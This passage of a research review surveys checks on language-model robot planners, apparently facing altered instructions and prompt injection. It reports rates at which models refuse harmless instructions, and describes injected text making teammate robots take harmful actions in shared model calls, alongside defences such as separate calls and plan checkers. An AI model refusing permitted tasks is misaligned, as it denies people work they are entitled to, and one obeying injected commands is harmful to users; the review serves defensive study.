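| the goal as misread from the altered text | stops it | passes it if the goal is still met | passes it |
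| the user's true goal | stops it | passes it if the goal is still met | stops it |

Neither study tested the kind of error in the last column. The RoboGuard study used harmful requests, and Altaweel and colleagues put harmful steps directly into the plans. Their low error rates are therefore evidence about dangerous plans, but provide almost none about the reworded instructions that made robot arms fail.

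Many plan checkers use a goal, but that goal has to be supplied to them. In *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (2025), a judge criticises each action against a given goal, and the planner revises the plan up to five times. In *PerceptTwin* (2026), the judge works separately from the planner but receives the user's prompt, so if someone has altered the prompt, the judge receives the altered version too. *VerifyLLM* (2025) describes a check for misplaced steps, missing prerequisites and redundant actions, but a plan for the cookbook can be free of all these faults. Backprompting recovered much of the loss on renamed puzzles, but there the checker had the true goal from the start.

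A checker that reads the altered text can still help if it makes different mistakes from the planner. Lan and colleagues found edits that misled Jev, but these edits misled other models less often, so a checker built on a different model would probably catch some errors. But an attacker who knew about the checker could search for an edit that misleads both.

Asking the user is more reliable. A robot could state the intended result ("I will put the cookbook on the hall table") and wait for a reply. This check does not depend on the wording of the original prompt, but it gets tiresome if the robot does it for every task.

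### PlanU: searching over outcomes

A planner can also test actions by their results. Like the highway study, *PlanU* (Deng, Deng and colleagues, 2025) uses Monte-Carlo tree search, but to find good plans. It tries actions, observes what happens and updates its estimate of how much reward each action leads to.

PlanU stores its value estimates as distributions because actions can fail at random. In one example, investment A always pays 0.9, while B pays 1 with 60% probability and otherwise nothing. RAP, an earlier tree search method, keeps only B's most frequent result, so it values B at 1 and chooses it. PlanU keeps both results, so it values B at 0.6 and chooses A.

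Deng and colleagues tested their search method, PlanU, on a cooking game and a household task, shuffling the prompt's sentences in one test and adding irrelevant remarks in another. PlanU learned slightly more slowly but eventually performed about as well. In the printed examples, the edits also changed some of the information in the prompts. The shuffled household prompt omits the sentence about the robot's hands being empty, and the padded cooking prompt mentions two cutting boards instead of one.

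This is probably because the prompt only influences where the search starts. The language model's probability for each action becomes the first estimate of how good that action is, and rewards then correct the estimate. In a simplified version, each estimate moves halfway towards the latest reward. A wrong action that starts at 0.6 and earns nothing falls to 0.3, 0.15 and then 0.075 after three failed attempts. If the right action started at 0.1, it now has the higher estimate, which undoes the prompt's influence.

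This protection depends on where the reward comes from. In the cooking game, the simulator gives a point for delivering the correct dish, and no edit to the prompt can change that. PlanU therefore has the true goal built in, which a robot in a real home does not. The search must also make mistakes to learn, which is harmless in a simulator but could break dishes in a real kitchen. Since the tests compare PlanU only with versions of itself, they do not show how much performance a planner without the search would have lost.

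### Separate model calls for separate robots

Some systems use one model call to choose actions for a whole team of robots, so text that reaches one robot sits in the same prompt as the other robots' observations. In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) studied injected commands in such a system, with GPT-4o-mini controlling simulated kitchen robots.

When two robots shared one model call and text was injected into one robot's observations, its teammate also took harmful actions in three of five runs. With a separate call for each robot, the teammate did so in none of five. This difference could be due to chance, but the harmful actions had spread to the teammate in all five of an earlier set of runs with a shared call, and separate calls also protected both teammates in a team of three.

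The robot that received the text still followed it, so completion of the attacker's goals fell from 90% to 50% rather than to zero. The robots also shared a memory, and a text designed to exploit it made the teammate take a harmful action in one of five runs. Although these results concern injected commands, RoboGuard follows the same design rule by hiding the user's prompt from its safety model, since text can't mislead a model that never receives it.

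### What the checks cost

The delay from checking a plan depends on what does the checking. Wang and colleagues found that checks made only of rules add almost no delay, trained classifiers add a little, and checks that call a large language model add the most. RoboGuard needs only one call, while PROTEA needs about two per action, or roughly 40 for a 20-step plan. On the cooking task, PlanU used about nine times as many model calls and 26 times as many tokens as ordinary step-by-step prompting. A delay of a few seconds is acceptable for a household planner but not for a model choosing highway manoeuvres. Models that control robots directly usually write no plan, so a check has to judge individual movements, and *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* warns that large models may be too slow for this.

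A check also needs accurate information about the scene. In the physical test of RoboGuard, the robot's map at first contained no people, so RoboGuard had no constraint about people until the sensors detected a person. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that a badly corrupted map would lead to safety failures. Adding camera images does not always help. When Wang and colleagues gave images to two classifiers that screened instructions, the share of unsafe cases they let through rose from 40% to 54% for one and from 33% to 64% for the other.

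Finally, checks also block some good plans, and the models themselves already refuse some harmless instructions. Across 72 models in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), the average refusal rate for harmless instructions was 11.9%, and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5%. Robots can complete more harmless tasks if they refuse only the dangerous part of a request. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that splits each instruction into parts, drops the unsafe ones and plans for the rest. On 97 long instructions that mixed safe and unsafe parts, the system completed the safe part 83.5% of the time and never carried out the unsafe part. It still takes its goal from the instruction, so it would also fetch the cookbook if it misread the title.

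*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) assigns a penalty to each kind of error and lets the robot ask a question as well as act or refuse. The penalty is 5 for acting on an ambiguous instruction, 4 for refusing a clear one, and 1 for asking about a clear one. If an instruction is clear with probability p and otherwise ambiguous, the expected penalty is 5(1 − p) for acting and p for asking, so the robot should act only if p is above 5/6, or about 83%. If the alternative is instead that the instruction is unsafe, the penalty for carrying it out is 20 and the threshold is about 95%.

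In text-only tests, three small models using this rule carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions. On household instructions, the rule's average penalty was 0.28 per instruction, against 0.57 to 0.83 for the alternatives, though each decision took eleven model outputs instead of one. The rule depends on p being accurate. If a misspelling made the model confident about the cookbook, p would be high and the robot would not ask.
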